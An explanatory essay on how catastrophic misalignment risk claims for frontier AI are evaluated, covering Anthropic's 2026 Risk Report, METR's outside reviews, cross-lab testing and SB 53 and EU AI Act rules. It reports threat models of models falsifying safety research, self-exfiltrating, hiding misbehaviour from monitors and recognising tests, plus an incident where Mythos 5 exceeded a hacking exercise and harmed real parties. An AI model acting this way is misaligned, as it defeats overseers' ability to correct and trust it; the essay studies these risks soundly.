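The company that builds an AI model also runs most of the tests on it and holds the records of how it behaved. Regulators, customers and the public have to act on the results, usually without being able to repeat the tests. Some developers now publish their reasoning about catastrophic risks and let outsiders review it. In the best-documented case, the developer and the reviewer agreed that the risk was low but disagreed about what would show this.

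### An argument in eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had by 15 July 2026, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic used internally. One section deals with misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

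The danger is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with its systems or decisions and so make a later disaster more likely. It might falsify the results of safety research, for example, or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic describes eight such pathways and breaks the expected harm from each kind of misalignment into three factors:

$$\text{expected harm} = \Pr(\text{misalignment}) \times \text{harm if nothing stops it} \times \Pr(\text{safeguards fail}).$$

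The table shows its judgements for misalignment that arises by accident.

| Kind of misalignment | Judgement before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

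These judgements make up five of the report's eight claims. Two others are that the list of pathways is good enough and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The remaining claim, which Anthropic puts first, is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that evaluates and restrains them. Much of the argument depends on this claim, because a model that could hide its misbehaviour would also produce reassuring test results.

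All these judgements are in words, and it isn't obvious how they combine. Anthropic gives four reasons why severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely:

- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no sign of it.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see.
- The training is unlikely to have produced a model that behaves well throughout and badly afterwards.
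- Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for misaligned behaviour in the finished models, found nothing of the kind.

Each piece of evidence alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" if they can fail separately. As a made-up example, suppose each piece is three times as likely to appear if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. Four independent pieces then shift the odds toward alignment by a factor of $3^4 = 81$. If a model that fools one method fools them all, the four together shift the odds by a factor of only 3.

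Anthropic lists this kind of weakness among its limitations. It concedes that its models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow. It had also not yet studied the transcripts of a serious incident involving Mythos 5 that a British government institute had reported ten days before the Risk Report came out.

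### The same answer by another route

The outside review came from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

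The two positions overlap, since Anthropic's first claim is also about limited capability. They differ on how much the other factors contribute, but this difference matters little until capabilities improve. The following numbers are made up. The harm factor is now the chance that a misaligned model can cause a catastrophe.

| | Chance of severe misalignment | Chance it is able to cause a catastrophe | Chance safeguards fail | Overall risk |
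|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, current model | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Reviewer, current model | 20% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Developer, next model | 1% | 50% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Reviewer, next model | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

The developer and the reviewer agree exactly about the current model, but their estimates for the next one differ by a factor of 100. Their agreement is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding whether to keep using July's models, but not for deciding whether to train a much stronger one.

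Limited capability is also hard to establish. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR concluded that it couldn't set a limit without more hard tasks. It still judged that the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. That judgement is reasonable, but it concerns the model's ability to do research, not its ability to deceive the people and programs that monitor it. METR therefore also relied on a good deal of judgement in concluding that the risk was low.

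The alignment assessment raises a different problem, which is how often it would miss a misaligned model. Let $p$ be the chance of misalignment before the assessment and $d$ the chance that the assessment detects it. If an aligned model always passes, the chance that a model which passed is misaligned is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 10%, a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment to about 0.6% if the assessment detects 95% of misaligned models, but only to about 5% if it detects half of them. This sensitivity was the main point of disagreement in a March review by METR (2026) of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Testers can estimate $d$ by training models to misbehave and checking whether the assessment catches them. Anthropic's experiments of this kind help, though a model that became misaligned by accident might be less conspicuous.

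METR began reviewing Anthropic's arguments in October 2025, when METR (2025) examined the claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development, but criticized part of Anthropic's evidence, a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

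Some of METR's criticisms in May were therefore about ordinary errors of survey design, which Anthropic could fix without any advance in the science of AI risk. The October criticism is harder to answer because nobody has an established way to rule out misalignment in a capable model.

### What reviewers see and what readers see

METR called the October review "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

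By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had announced new terms. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun that six METR staff had received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. They also got company computers and desks, and Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

METR had greater access for its next reviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

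The greater access didn't give the public more of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. It also listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers have to take much more on trust in this deeper assessment than in the lightweight October review, which gave them the reviewers' full text.

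Even complete access wouldn't always settle the argument. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it.

The Mythos 5 incident is a clearer example, because two organisations studied the same behaviour and published on the same day. The UK AI Security Institute had given the model a hacking exercise with live internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer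 models behaved better because of better training or because they more often realised they were in a test. If training is the reason, behaviour should also improve in real use, but it may not if the models are only recognising tests. More runs of the same test would measure the improvement more precisely, but to find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to vary how much the exercise resembled a test.

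Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims are too general to prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would rather have investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy practices that work, and outside scientists could join the argument. Readers could also judge whether the evaluator had done a good job, which is hard when a reviewer, like a developer, publishes only a verdict.

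### One set of scenarios for many models

An outside tester could ask a much narrower question and test many models on the same terms. In a made-up example, the tester runs the same 25 scenarios on three developers' models and counts how often each model cheats on its task. Model A cheats in 1% of runs, model B in 4% and model C in 50%.

Such a comparison is hard to make from developers' own reports, because each company chooses its own tests and definition of misbehaviour. With shared scenarios and scoring, the large gap between model C and the other two would be informative.

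The small gap between models A and B would need more caution. An average can hide the pattern of failures, as it did for the steady and erratic policies. If model B cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, a different choice of scenarios could easily change its score. It would help buyers to see the rate for each scenario, along with the number of attempts and the scorer's error rate, which also matter for attack success rates.

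A ranking also can't show whether the best score is good enough. If model A's rate carried over to ordinary work, an office that gave it 1,000 tasks a day would get about ten cases of cheating a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the kind of cheating and whether anyone notices it. The test wouldn't measure a model's ability to cause a catastrophe either, and METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because of limits on that ability.

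A low rate also does not show why a model behaved well. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A developer that trained its model on similar scenarios might greatly improve the model's score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. RL researchers face the same problem when they tune on the task whose results they will report.

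METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed all four companies over the same month. In a June progress report, METR (2026) rated incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and one for how deceptive it was. These scales require judgement, but they let readers compare incidents that no benchmark designer had planned. METR also favours assessing companies periodically instead of assessing each model at its release, which makes sense when a company may use a model such as Model 2 internally without selling it.

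### Developers and governments test together

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts and scheming. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things.

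Both companies found faults in their own models as well as their rival's. Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were among the best at following the right instruction when two conflicted, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks.

Some of the results depended on settings. In OpenAI's scheming tests, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on, although reasoning before answering might be expected to make a model safer. In the factual tests, which didn't allow web browsing, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and got more wrong. Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The gap might have been quite different with web access.

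OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for an exact like-for-like comparison, because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them. The drone researchers had the same problem with tuning. The exercise was better at finding faults a developer had missed than at ranking the two companies. Researchers from both told the news site TechCrunch that they wanted to repeat it with newer models and more subjects, and hoped other laboratories would do the same.

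Government institutes have focused more on how to test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with a pilot in which several members tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* is the participants' report on a later exercise, in which Singapore's institute led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and a language model judged the replies.

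The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the automated judge's reliability varied too. The institutes recommended translations that fit the local culture, tougher checks of the instructions given to automated judges, and clearer guidelines for human judges. A word-for-word translation can change what the test measures even if the procedure stays the same, because a threat that is obvious in one language may sound odd or harmless in another.

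A third exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking ability. The institutes explicitly put methods ahead of results because agent testing was so new. As a result, buyers couldn't use the exercise to determine which agent was safest, but later testers had a better chance of finding out.

### What the law asks for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

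The act defines a catastrophe in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. This gives developers part of a common success criterion. But each developer chooses its own tests, number of attempts allowed and acceptable level of risk, so two companies can comply fully and still publish results that aren't comparable.

The European Union's AI Act formally requires more. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial tests. The accompanying voluntary code of practice covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. It calls for rigorous, reproducible evaluations and, with some exceptions, independent outside evaluators. It doesn't prescribe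 a single set of tasks or a pass mark, so developers still decide most of the terms on which their models are compared.

Critics think companies use this freedom too much. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a dispute between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that Anthropic had supplemented its main safety policy with a weaker compliance framework that had no binding rules on internal use of its models. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility and pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including its support for SB 53.

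Developers also publish some things the law doesn't require. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the August report revealed a good deal that Anthropic could have withheld. Stricter rules might make developers less candid if they made every admission a legal liability, but rules that protected honest disclosure could avoid this.

### Whether to leave the methods open

The best argument against fixing the tests in law is that today's practice may soon look foolish. When the UK institute tested Mythos 5, its hacking exercises routinely included live internet access, but Anthropic notes that they no longer do. A regulation written a few months earlier to standardise tests could have required every laboratory to use a setting that exposed real people to harm. Developers can also train models to pass fixed tests, and such tests may miss new kinds of misbehaviour.

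Cotra makes a related argument that investigators should form hypotheses and look for varied ways to test them, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She still wants industry-wide technical standards that also apply internationally, but thinks they require a shared understanding of current risks and of how well companies' precautions work.

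However, if every developer can choose its own method, weak evidence is hard to tell from strong evidence, and a company can always defend a poor test by pointing out that the science is young. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that many studies of misalignment need better evidence before critical safety decisions rest on them. Capabilities may also improve faster than the methods. A regulator that waited for scientists to agree might have no usable standard for the first model that could no longer be considered low-risk just because its capabilities were limited.

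Regulators could standardize what developers report before standardizing how developers test. They could require each result to include the exact model version, the safeguards and tools in use, the number of attempts, and the scoring rule and its known errors. Navaie proposes similar norms for alignment research. Regulators could also require a small set of shared tests alongside each company's own, much as DARPA combined two kinds of test for speech recognition. Anyone could still develop better tests under these requirements.

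Developers could also report how many deliberately misaligned models their assessment failed to catch, and let an outside team build some of those models. Anthropic and METR could then argue about a measured detection rate, even if they still disagreed about how closely the planted faults resembled real ones.
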